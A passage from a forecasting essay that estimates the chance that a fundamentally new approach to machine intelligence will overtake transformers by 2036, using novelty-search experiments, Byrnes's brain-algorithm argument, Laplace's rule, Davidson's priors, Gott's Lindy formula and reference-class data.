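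But these are three successes, and people remember the experts who were wrong about them. Controlled nuclear fusion shows that researchers who know what they are looking for can still face decades of engineering, and that experts can be much too optimistic about it. The sun shows that fusion is possible, and physicists know what combination of temperature, density and time they need. They have measured their progress towards it for decades. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that a way to release fusion energy under control would be found within twenty years, but there is still no fusion power station.

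### How a clear target can mislead

Inventors who built flapping wings were misled by a real example of flight. A computer experiment shows that a search can also go wrong when the searchers know exactly where the target is. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. Their program kept a population of 250 networks, scored each one, and bred new networks from the high scorers with small random changes. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal, and otherwise ended after 250,000 trials.

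They compared two rules for the score and kept everything else the same. The objective rule rewarded closeness to the goal with a score of *b* − *d*, where *d* is the robot's final distance from the goal and *b* is a constant that keeps the score positive. The novelty rule ignored the goal and rewarded the robot for ending up somewhere new. Its score was ρ = (1/*k*)·Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), the average squared distance between the robot's final position *x* and the *k* = 15 nearest final positions μᵢ of other robots. These other robots included an archive of unusual earlier ones. As a check, they also ran the program with random scores.

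| Maze | Objective rule | Novelty rule | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs | 21 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 runs | 5 of 100 runs | not reported |

In the hard maze, some dead ends lie close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. The objective rule therefore favoured robots that got stuck in the dead ends, and did no better than chance. Under the novelty rule, a dead end stopped earning rewards once enough robots had been there, so the search moved on. Intermediate results that eventually lead to an objective are called stepping stones. Nobody can know in advance which results these are, and Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the objective, the harder it is to write a score that rewards them.

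They found a similar but smaller effect when they evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. Over 50 runs, the novelty rule produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for a rule that rewarded distance. A robot that is just beginning to swing its legs tends to fall over, so the distance rule discarded the movement that walking requires.

This applies to machine intelligence most directly where developers choose what to fund by benchmark scores. A new approach will usually start out worse than transformers, which have had years of tuning and enormous budgets. If a laboratory, or an automated search over network designs, keeps only what beats the transformer in early tests, it will discard any approach that has to perform worse before it performs better. Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* applies the idea to inventions in general. Engineers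 developed the magnetron for radar, and its use for cooking became clear only in 1946, when one melted a chocolate bar in Percy Spencer's pocket. Someone trying to build a better oven would not have started with radar. Such examples are easy to find in hindsight, though, and Fermi's team reached its goal by following the objective rule, raising one number until it was high enough.

The maze experiment differs from AI research in several ways. The hard maze had an exit, and the experimenters knew where it was. They could also run the search 40 times, with up to 250,000 trials each that took little compute, whereas the history of a research field happens once and a single large training run can cost many millions of dollars. Researchers can also work out why something failed instead of relying only on a score. Many of them already follow their curiosity, so real research has never been guided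 purely by an objective.

The results with two outer walls removed are the most relevant for a forecaster. Robots could then wander into empty space, where every new position counted as novel but gave no information about the maze. The novelty rule succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than the objective rule. Research is probably closer to this version, because there are unlimited new and useless ways to build a learning system. Lehman and Stanley say it would be a mistake to conclude that novelty search is "better", and they doubt it would suit classifying patterns, which has no natural equivalent of walls.

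Even the novelty rule depended on knowledge of the target. The experimenters had to choose what counted as different behaviour, and they chose the robot's final position, which is what matters in a maze. When they used distance from the goal instead, so that robots in different places could look the same, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. They also had to check each robot against the goal to know when to stop. Researchers looking for a new approach to machine intelligence can make a similar check, using a test such as Epoch's index to see whether a finished system is better than today's, but they can't use it to pick out which weak prototypes will lead to such a system.

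### The brain as a partial target

Researchers have different amounts of guidance at each of the three levels of change. At the architecture level, they have a good measure. They can train two designs on the same data, as the Olmo Hybrid team did, and see whether one achieves the same ability with less computing or more ability with the same amount. Such comparisons can still mislead if a design's advantage appears only at very large scale or on new chips.

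There must be a way to learn from far less data, on far less power, than large language models use, because the human brain does it. The brain runs on about 20 watts. A child may hear something like a hundred million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train large language models on trillions of tokens. The comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. Researchers can recognise progress towards closing it by testing how much a system learns from a fixed, small amount of data.

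That makes the brain a partial target, because it sets a standard for performance without showing which of its features produce it. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, the cortex (the brain's folded outer part) has about six layers, chemical signals change how connections strengthen, and the whole brain controls a body. Any of these features could be essential, or could be incidental, as flapping was to flight. Today's networks already borrow the idea of units with adjustable connections, and nobody knows how many of the brain's other features matter.

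### Byrnes's argument for an undiscovered method

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes a detailed case that something important does remain. Byrnes is a physicist by training who studies brain algorithms and AI safety at Astera, a research organisation. He thinks the human cortex more or less runs one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, and that this algorithm starts from random settings and learns nearly everything. Like Erdil, he argues that the algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome. And humans, with the same brain design throughout, invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution could have prepared them for.

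His evidence that nobody has found this algorithm is that nobody can run it. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into a simulation that learned language, did science and ran companies. The existing simulations are toys.

Such a valuable method could still be undiscovered, although Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also suggests that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, might have a short and elegant solution even though people have looked for one for a very long time. He made that comparison before the recent surge in mathematical results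 from AI systems, but it remains true that a short answer can be hard to find.

He believes the method exists and expects that training a human-level system with it would take about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10^22 operations. That is about a fiftieth of what Erdil estimates should be enough. He also expects the method to look unimportant almost until the end. Once it does something impressive that language models cannot do, he thinks it would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, meaning a system much better than people at nearly everything. He thinks the whole change might take two years at most.

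Byrnes guesses that the new approach will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between about 2030 and 2050. Spreading the probability evenly over that range would put about a third of it before the end of 2036. The even spread is an assumption, and "probably" allows for later dates or none, so the figure should be somewhat lower. Some of what he has in mind might also fail to meet the learning-level statement. If the brain's method turned out to be a form of gradient descent, a network using it would qualify only if its developer trained it without human-made data.

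### Objections to his argument

The main objection to the sudden arrival comes from Ryan, a commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*. He argues that before anyone has a complete version of a brain-like method, someone will have a worse one that needs perhaps a thousand times more computing. Developers would run it on large clusters and combine it with language models, so its effects would show up in the existing trends, though perhaps as a bend in them. He adds that a simple core does not imply quick development. Someone could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, yet the models took many years of research to develop. Game-playing programs also took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He estimates that going from a skilled player's level in Go to far above the best human's takes 30 to 300 times more computing.

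Another commenter supports him by arguing that evolution improves things through small steps, each useful on its own, so the brain must consist of many separately useful parts, and researchers should find them one by one. A reply in the same discussion objects that engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines that each worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in. The commenter who made the evolutionary argument also concedes that one of evolution's innovations could have produced most of the value.

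Byrnes accepts that there will be weaker versions, but he thinks they will do nothing that language models can't already do, so people will have little reason to notice them. He also thinks that AI researchers already know about every part of the brain worth borrowing except the cortex's algorithm. He may be right, but he gives no direct evidence that the gap between becoming useful and leading the field is so narrow, and the history of neural networks counts against it. Companies used them to read handwritten digits in the 1990s, long before they led the field. Ryan's expectation therefore seems more likely, although superconductors show that a field can go from nothing to a large advance within months.

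The dispute matters to a forecaster because it is about whether early signs will point towards the discovery. If Ryan is right, people should see a partly successful brain-like system some years before one takes the lead, so if there are none in 2033, that would be good evidence that none will lead by the end of 2036. The same observation would be much weaker evidence if Byrnes is right.

Another objection is that there may be no single method to discover. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes two opposing views of the brain. In the first, which Byrnes shares, one general algorithm does most of the learning. In the second, called evolved modularity, the brain is a messy collection of specialised mechanisms, many of them innate. If evolved modularity is closer to the truth, copying the brain would mean working out one mechanism after another. The size of the genome limits how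 long the instructions can be, but it does not settle which view is right, because even a small fraction of its roughly 750 megabytes is plenty of room for a complicated design.

Some readers of Byrnes's post made the opposite objection, that researchers may have found most of the method already. Brains may do roughly what large networks do, only more efficiently. Several quite different designs also perform about as well as transformers, which could mean that scale matters more than the algorithm. Another reader replied that these designs might all share a defect, since they all learn in the same way. The similar performance fits both explanations, so it should change a forecast only slightly.

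Byrnes also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but says he won't argue for this in the post. In the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, the interviewer was surprised by how capable Anthropic's coding tool had become, but the two still discussed brain-like AI as a qualitatively different next generation. A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether language models can reach superintelligence, because a new approach can take the lead even if it isn't necessary, though developers would then have less reason to look for one.

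Despite these objections, the brain is still good evidence that a better way of learning exists and that it does not need a data centre. It is weak evidence that the method is simple, and almost no evidence about when someone will find it. People had the brain as an example throughout the twentieth century without finding the method, just as Cayley had the same birds to study as Wilbur Wright but did not achieve powered flight.

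### An approach unlike brains or current networks

At the foundation level, there is almost no guidance. The brain doesn't help, because it is a network of neurons. Some systems have shown narrow ability without neural networks, such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through moves and applying hand-written rules. Evolution produced eyes and wings without any neurons, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an entire planet, so it hardly suggests a practical method.

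Theory helps a little more. Around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The definition is exact and does not mention neurons. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and researchers have no agreed way to tell which practical design is closest to AIXI. They are in a worse position than Szilard was in 1934, because he could test one element after another.

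Some foundation-level ideas are easier to describe than others. A revival of symbolic reasoning has a long literature, and its supporters have a partial target because they can test for what it should do better, such as keeping track of facts and following rules without mistakes. Researchers have no example to copy and no list of missing parts for a machine unlike a brain, a current network or a symbolic program. Nobody can say whether they are close to building one, and benchmark scores wouldn't show it, whether they rose or stayed flat.

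The probability is still above zero. Kamerlingh Onnes found superconductivity while measuring something else, and Bednorz and Müller found superconductors that work at higher temperatures in materials that the accepted rules advised against. But a forecaster cannot estimate how far away a discovery is, or count the steps that remain, when no one can describe it. Any probability for this part of the foundation level has to be based on how often unguided discoveries happen and how long this one has gone without happening.

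## Taking a starting probability from elapsed time

A forecaster who cannot describe a discovery can still count the years people have gone without making it. Several methods turn this count into a probability using almost no other information. For the ten years to the end of 2036, they can give probabilities from about 1% to well over 50%, depending mostly on the year the count starts and how hard the discovery looked at the outset.

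### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all anyone knows is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing past failures by past days gives a zero chance that it won't rise, which is too confident for someone who has watched only three sunrises. Laplace's rule of succession treats each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of failure. The philosopher John D. Norton recounts that Laplace applied the rule to five thousand years of history, about 1.8 million days, and stated the answer as a bet.

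The same reasoning works for a discovery. Let *p* be the chance that someone makes it in any one year, and suppose that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance of *n* years in a row without success is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is tiny if *p* is large, so each unsuccessful year shifts belief towards lower values of *p*. After *n* such years the probability density of *p* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n*, where the factor *n* + 1 makes the total come to 1. The chance of success in the next year is the average value of *p*:

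∫₀¹ *p*(*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

After eight years without success, the chance of success in the ninth is 1/10. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then taking the average gives the same answer.

To get the chance of no discovery in the next *m* years, the forecaster multiplies the yearly chances of no discovery, counting each year without one as another failure. The product is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so the chance of a discovery in that period is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

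In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used this rule as the starting point for a forecast of artificial general intelligence, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and for no more money. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the Dartmouth workshop founded the field, and had since heard only how much effort went into research and that nobody had succeeded. He asked what that person should believe. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without success, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. The chance of failure in all 16 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

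Davidson was forecasting general AI, not a new approach. The first general AI could be a transformer, which would involve no change of approach, and a new approach could overtake transformers without being general. His percentages therefore can't be used as the chance of a new approach, although his method can be applied to either event.

He also rejected the 20%. With *n* = 0 the rule gives 1/2, so the people at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance (10/11) within ten. His later post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* adds that the rule would have given a 50% chance to nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb, and to the collapse of the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, in its first year. The rule leaves out the good reasons people had, before the count began, to think all of these unlikely.

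The estimate also depends on how long a trial is assumed to last, even though that choice changes nothing about the research. The chance of general AI within the first ten years is 91% with one-year trials, 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

### Davidson's repair

Davidson kept the structure of the rule and let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's version fixes.

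The first-trial probability is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. For one-year trials, Davidson preferred 1/300, within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 that he based on the record of other technologies and mathematical problems.

The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failure lowers the first estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance for the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). If the first estimate is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success, the estimate drops to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small, so he mostly used one virtual success.

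Failures are counted from the start date, and the trial definition determines what counts as one attempt. He usually set the start date at 1956 and initially treated each calendar year as a trial.

With *N* = 300, one virtual success and 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/364. The chance of failing for sixteen years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379. The chance of success within sixteen years is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%, compared with Laplace's 20%.

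In general, with one virtual success, the chance over the next *m* years is *m*/(*m* + *n* + *N* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* = 2. Choosing 1/300 instead of 1/2 therefore has exactly the same effect as adding 298 unsuccessful years to the record. This also explains why Davidson's result depends much more on the first-trial probability than on the start date, as these figures of his for general AI by 2036 show:

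| First-trial probability | Counting from 2000 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Davidson included 2000 because computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around then, and 1650 because philosophers were starting to represent reasoning with symbols. Someone could also argue that people have tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally gives about 0.2%, but this treats a Bronze Age year as being as productive as a modern one. When Davidson weighted the years by economic growth, the period before 1956 counted as about 220 modern years, and the estimate at 1/300 came to 2.7%.

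He then used other trials in place of the calendar year, such as a 1% increase in total research to date or in the computing power of the largest training run. Both have grown quickly, so each year contains more trials, and his central estimate rose to 8% for research and 15% for computing. For his overall figure, he gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that general AI can never be built. The weighted sum of 4%, 8% and 15% is about 8%, and his full calculation, which reduces the weight of the versions that fit the long record of failure worst, gives the same result. Less and more optimistic settings gave a range of 1% to 18%.

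In Davidson's model, sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The long record of disappointment in artificial intelligence therefore has much less influence on the estimate than the first guess does, though many people treat that record as strong evidence against success. So a forecaster whose estimate is far below 5% must have thought from the beginning that the task would take hundreds or thousands of years.

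### Gott's formula and Lindy's law

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found a way to use elapsed time without choosing a first-trial probability. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott reasoned that his visit came at no special point in the Wall's history, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life. If that half was just beginning, a quarter of the Wall's life was over and it had 24 years left. If that half was about to end, three quarters of its life was over and it had 2⅔ years left. The Wall fell 20 years later, within this range.

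The general formula takes a few steps. Let *a* be the present age of something and *T* its total lifetime. If the present is a random moment in that lifetime, the fraction *a*/*T* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The thing ends within the next *t* years if *T* is at most *a* + *t*, which is the same as saying that *a*/*T* is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*), or

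*t*/(*a* + *t*).

When *t* equals *a*, the chance is one half. This is Lindy's law, under which a thing's median remaining lifetime equals its current age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers set at Lindy's, a delicatessen. Gott's formula is almost the same as Laplace's *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1), since the extra 1 hardly matters once the record is long.

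In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) derive the formula without assuming that the present is a random moment. They begin with the problem that the answer from Laplace's rule depends on the length of a trial. Suppose a region has had no earthquake for ten years, and its architects want to know the chance of one in the next ten. The rule gives 1/3 if a trial is a decade and 10/21, or 48%, if it is a year. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 1/2, the same as Gott's formula gives.

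They suggest replacing the trials with a rate. Suppose events of some kind arrive at a constant rate of λ a year, and nobody knows λ. A prior that treats years, months and centuries alike must be proportional to 1/λ, which gives equal weight to every factor of ten, much as Erdil's estimate from computing power did. Now suppose there has been one event, followed by *a* years without another. The event multiplies the prior by λ, which cancels the 1/λ, and the quiet years multiply it by e^(−λ*a*). After scaling, the density of λ is *a*e^(−λ*a*). The chance of *t* more quiet years is then

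∫₀^∞ *a*e^(−λ*a*) e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *a*/(*a* + *t*),

so the chance of another event within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*), exactly as Gott has it.

The single event matters a great deal. Sevilla and Erdil point out that if the forecaster chose to start the count at an event, that event is not really evidence about the rate. They still count one event, because the formula gives no usable answer without it, and they warn that this makes very low rates look less likely than they should. The rule therefore does worst when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. A fundamentally different approach to machine intelligence may well be such a case, because the record since the transformer covers only nine years.

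### The example to the end of 2036

Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law in May 2026, in the Astral Codex Ten post that arranged advances in a family tree. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally revolutionary advance was nine more years. Modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was sixteen years old, so the median wait for its equal was sixteen more. For an advance *a* years old, the chance of an equal within *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). This reaches 25% at *t* = *a*/3, which is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning. He concluded that people who think general AI needs a new paradigm still have no reason to assume it is far off.

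He expects the next advance sooner than this, because the number of researchers has grown so fast and AI systems will increasingly do research themselves. He thinks a field's growth usually offsets the difficulty of finding new ideas once the easiest have been found, so the time between advances stays about constant.

The chance over the ten years from the end of 2026 is 10/19, or about 53%, if we count elapsed time from the transformer. It is 10/26, or about 38%, if we count from 2010, and 10/78, or about 13%, if we count from the first neural networks in the late 1950s, some 68 years ago.

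Those figures use the median form of the law. Ord points out that Mandelbrot and the essayist Nassim Taleb instead made the average remaining life equal to the present age. No distribution can satisfy both rules at every age, so a forecaster has to choose. For the average form, the chance of surviving another *t* years is (*a*/(*a* + *t*))², which falls much faster. Taleb later proposed a mechanism in which everything starts equally robust and then drifts up or down at random until it hits a lower limit and ends. That gives a survival chance of √(*a*/(*a* + *t*)) and a median remaining life of three times the present age. The ten-year chances under the three forms are far apart:

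| Counting from | Median form | Average form | Random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 53% | 78% | 31% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 38% | 62% | 22% |
| First neural networks, late 1950s | 13% | 24% | 7% |

Laplace's rule and both of Gott's derivations lead to the median form, which is a fair reason to prefer it. But there isn't enough data on how long approaches to artificial intelligence last to tell which form fits them.

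### The randomly chosen moment

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's assumption that we observe a thing at a random moment in its life can't predict how much longer it will last once we know its age. In a large collection of things, each at a random point in its life, about half will last at least as long again as they already have. But a forecaster who learns that one of them is nine years old should look only at the nine-year-olds, and how many of those reach eighteen depends on how long such things usually last. If everything in the collection lasts exactly ten years, a nine-year-old has one year left, although Gott's formula gives it an even chance of lasting at least nine more.

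In 1999 Caves tested the rule on dogs, collecting the ages of 24 that belonged to people in his physics department. Six were over ten years old, and Gott's rule gave each of them an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would die before then. Gott declined and said his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. All six had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

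Gott has had more success with Broadway shows. He gave each of the 44 plays running on the day his 1993 paper appeared a 95% range from 1/39 of its current run to 39 times its current run. By 2016, Ord reports, 42 had closed, all within the range. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the range is enormous and the plays were sampled without regard to age, which is the only situation in which Caves agrees that the rule must work. Ord likewise distinguishes calibration from accuracy. If someone guessed every year of a person's life that the person would live as long again, half the guesses would be too high and half too low, but most would be badly wrong.

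Gott also derived his formula by starting from ignorance of a thing's total lifetime *T*, expressed as a prior proportional to 1/*T*. He multiplied this by another 1/*T*, reasoning that any particular age is less likely to turn up in a longer life. The result is proportional to 1/*T*² for lifetimes above the present age, which gives the formula. Caves replies that long-lived things are also more likely to be in progress when somebody looks, and that this exactly cancels the second factor. He argues that a forecaster therefore has to start with a 1/*T*² prior to get Gott's formula. He accepts that prior, and with it the formula, when a thing has "no identifiable time scales".

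That condition is hard to meet here. A new idea takes time to go from publication to the lead, two to five years in the transformer's case, and this delay sets some lower limit on how soon a replacement could come. Nobody knows of a comparable upper limit, since an approach could keep its lead for five years or for a century. Gott's formula is therefore easier to defend for the long end of the range than for Alexander's three years.

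Other information can also replace elapsed time as the basis for an estimate. In 1996 Gott applied his rule to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. It gave them about a 10% chance of winning by 2005, the year they did win. If each of the thirty teams had an equal chance every season, their chance of winning by then would have been 26%. Nobody has a count of rival approaches to machine intelligence that would allow the same calculation, but the example shows how much one relevant fact can change an estimate.

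Ord's defence of Lindy's law works without assuming that we observe something at a random moment in its life. If the hazard rate is constant but unknown, each year that something survives is evidence that its rate is low, so the estimate of its remaining life should rise. This holds even if a long-lived approach isn't getting harder to replace, because only the observer's information changes. Ord shows that the effect persists even when the hazard rate rises as a fixed power of time. It disappears if the rate rises exponentially, which may well happen if the rate follows the number of researchers and the computing power they use.

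### What the clock is timing

Even if the formula is sound, Alexander used it to estimate when to expect an advance as revolutionary as the transformer, and such an advance need not be a different approach. Reasoning models were arguably that revolutionary, yet they do not count as a change at any level. If another advance like that arrived in 2030, Alexander would be right about the timing, but none of the three statements for 2036 would have come true.

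Someone could instead read the three percentages as the chance that each branch of the family tree loses its lead by the end of 2036. The percentages then overlap, because a system that is not a neural network would displace deep learning and the transformer as well. Subtracting the overlaps gives about 14% for an architecture-level change, 26% for a learning-level change and 13% for a foundation-level change, which makes a learning-level change nearly twice as likely as an architecture-level one. That is very hard to believe, since hybrids already exist that would count as an architecture-level change if they led, while nobody has a serious replacement for gradient descent at large scale. The formula gives this result because it uses only the age of each branch and ignores everything known about its rivals.

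The start date is also open to dispute. The forecast is about an approach taking the lead, so the count should arguably begin when the current approach took the lead, not when it was invented. The transformer took the lead in 2019 or 2022, depending on what leading means, which gives a probability of 10/17 (59%) or 10/14 (71%). The choice of start date matters most at the foundation level, where counting from the return of neural networks in 2012 instead of from their invention raises the probability from 13% to 42%.

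Forecasters also choose these dates knowing what happened next. They count from 2017, rather than from the dates of the many other designs of that period, because the transformer turned out to matter. The formula gives its highest probabilities of change just after such a date. At the end of 2018, when the transformer was about a year old, it gave an 89% chance that something would replace it by the end of 2026. On the public evidence, nothing did. One case cannot refute a probability of 89%, but the same fault led the formula to give the Dartmouth researchers an even chance of success in their first year.

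In *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, Davidson advises starting the clock when the event first became much more likely than before, and averaging over several dates if none is obvious. Averaging 53%, 38% and 13% would make little sense, because they are answers to different questions. His first-trial probability helps more. If it is set at 1/300, the ten-year chance is 10/318, or 3.1%, counting from 2017, and 10/379, or 2.6%, counting from 1956. Gott's formula gives 53% and 12.5% for the same two dates. The start date therefore matters little to a forecaster with a firm view of how hard the discovery is.

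He also says when it is reasonable to do without such a view. For example, if we ask how long Christianity will last, its two thousand years of survival is the main evidence anyone has, and it outweighs most first guesses. Transformers have been around for only nine years, which is too short a record to outweigh first guesses about how long they will last.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

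The problem is that somebody has to choose the first-trial probability. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's model, says that the model depends very heavily on this number, which comes from a subjective choice of comparison cases. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the guide, called the method "useless" and not even semi-informative. The commenter could accept, at this level of abstraction, that researchers either have or have not built general AI, but argued that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible probability for it, let alone one that bears on every later attempt.

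The objection describes research accurately. No laboratory made a single attempt at general AI in 1956 that either succeeded or failed, and one year's work changes what people can do in the next. A reader of Davidson's post made the related point that the chance of success should rise over time rather than stay constant, because technology improves.

Davidson replies that nobody has to believe in the trials. The model amounts to a probability distribution over how long the search will take, and the forecaster can start from that distribution directly. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within the first 299 years. This claim is meaningful, though hard to defend, and people make similar guesses about other long projects.

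He also tested the assumption of a constant chance with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly falls. After a few decades they gave results within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps there are must allow that only one may remain. He concedes that he tried only a few such models and others might differ more, and that his framework excludes evidence about how close researchers are. For general AI that is a large omission, and it probably made his estimates for the first few years too high.

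That omission matters much less for a machine unlike anything yet described, since there is hardly any such evidence to exclude. The method also suits this event better than it suits general AI, because the record is clear that no such machine has led the field in the seventy years from 1956 to the end of 2026. The chance of one doing so by the end of 2036 is 10/(10 + 70 + *N* − 1), where 1/*N* is the starting value for the first year. Laplace's 1/2 gives 12%, 1/100 gives 5.6%, 1/300 gives 2.6% and 1/1000 gives 0.9%. Davidson chose the last three starting values for general AI, which people were deliberately trying to build and could at least describe. A discovery that nobody can describe might well deserve a lower one, but we can't work out how much lower from elapsed time.

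## Choosing comparison cases when none fits well

Davidson based his first-trial probability on the record of other technologies and mathematical problems. The choice of past cases can change an estimate like this more than any calculation that follows.

### The reference class problem

In the boiler example, 40 in 100 boilers of the same make and age failed within ten years. Suppose that 60 in 100 boilers in hard-water areas fail in that time, but only 15 in 100 boilers serviced every year do. The household's boiler belongs to all three groups, and all three frequencies are correct, but the household can't tell from the records which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In 1949 Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That works if someone has kept records of regularly serviced boilers of this make in hard-water areas, but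 often nobody has. The narrowest possible class contains only the household's own boiler, which hasn't failed yet, so it can't provide a useful failure rate.

Many philosophers thought this was a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects the other main accounts as well. If probability is a reasonable degree of belief, we still have to say which facts about the boiler make a belief reasonable, and different facts support different numbers. Letting people believe whatever they like avoids the problem, but then we can't explain why anyone should act on 40% instead of 15%. Hájek concluded that the basic probabilities are conditional. The boiler has one chance of failing given its make and another given the hard water, and there may be no further fact about its real chance of failing.

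The household can compare its boiler with other boilers. We could compare a fundamentally different approach to machine intelligence with unsolved problems, sudden advances in technology, or past upheavals in artificial intelligence, but it resembles each in only one or two ways.

A forecaster can still work out the ten-year chance for several classes that have little in common, and report all the results. The choice of class hardly matters if the results are close, and if they are far apart, readers can see how much a single figure would have depended on it. Similar classes, such as inventions in physics and inventions in chemistry, are less useful for this because they may agree only because they share the same faults.

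### Mathematical conjectures

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that people think is true but nobody has proved or disproved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts measured how long conjectures stay open. In 2014 the group collected conjectures it found on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. It updated the list in 2020.

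Averaging the time to solution would leave out every conjecture that is still open, which would make mathematics look faster than it is. The group used a standard method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which keeps the open ones in. For each age at which someone settled a conjecture, let *n* be the number still open just before that age and *d* the number settled at it. The share still open after *t* years is then the product

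*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

over all such ages *i* up to *t*. A conjecture that someone posed in 1990 and nobody had settled by 2020 counts in *n* up to the age of 30 and then drops out, so nobody has to guess when its solution will come.

The result was close to an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so about half of the conjectures were still open after 117 years. On such a curve, the yearly chance of a solution, *h*, is constant. Since (1 − *h*)^117 = 1/2, *h* is about 0.59%. The chance of a solution within ten years is 1 − 2^(−10/117), or about 6%.

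Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures that people remember. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the estimated half-life too short. But a conjecture may also become famous because it is hard, which would make the estimate too long. Recently solved conjectures are easy to remember too. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases. The late part of the curve also depends on few cases.

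Two larger reasons to doubt that 6% applies to a new approach point in opposite directions. Mathematicians working on a conjecture have a known target, and researchers looking for an unknown approach may not, which suggests a lower figure. But 6% is the chance of solving one particular conjecture, while any new approach that took the lead would count, which suggests a higher figure. If ten undiscovered approaches existed, and each independently had a 6% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would be about 45%. The dataset doesn't show how many exist.

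### Sudden jumps in technology

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts also looked for abrupt progress in 37 technological trends, such as building height and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the team extended the earlier trend, either as a straight line or as growth by a constant percentage, and calculated how many extra years it would have taken to reach the same level. For example, flight speed records were rising by about 16 mph a year when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record in 1956. The team counted that flight as 19 years of progress at once, or roughly 300 mph ahead of the trend. Grace called a jump robust if, in her judgment, it was clearly outside any plausible extension of the past trend.

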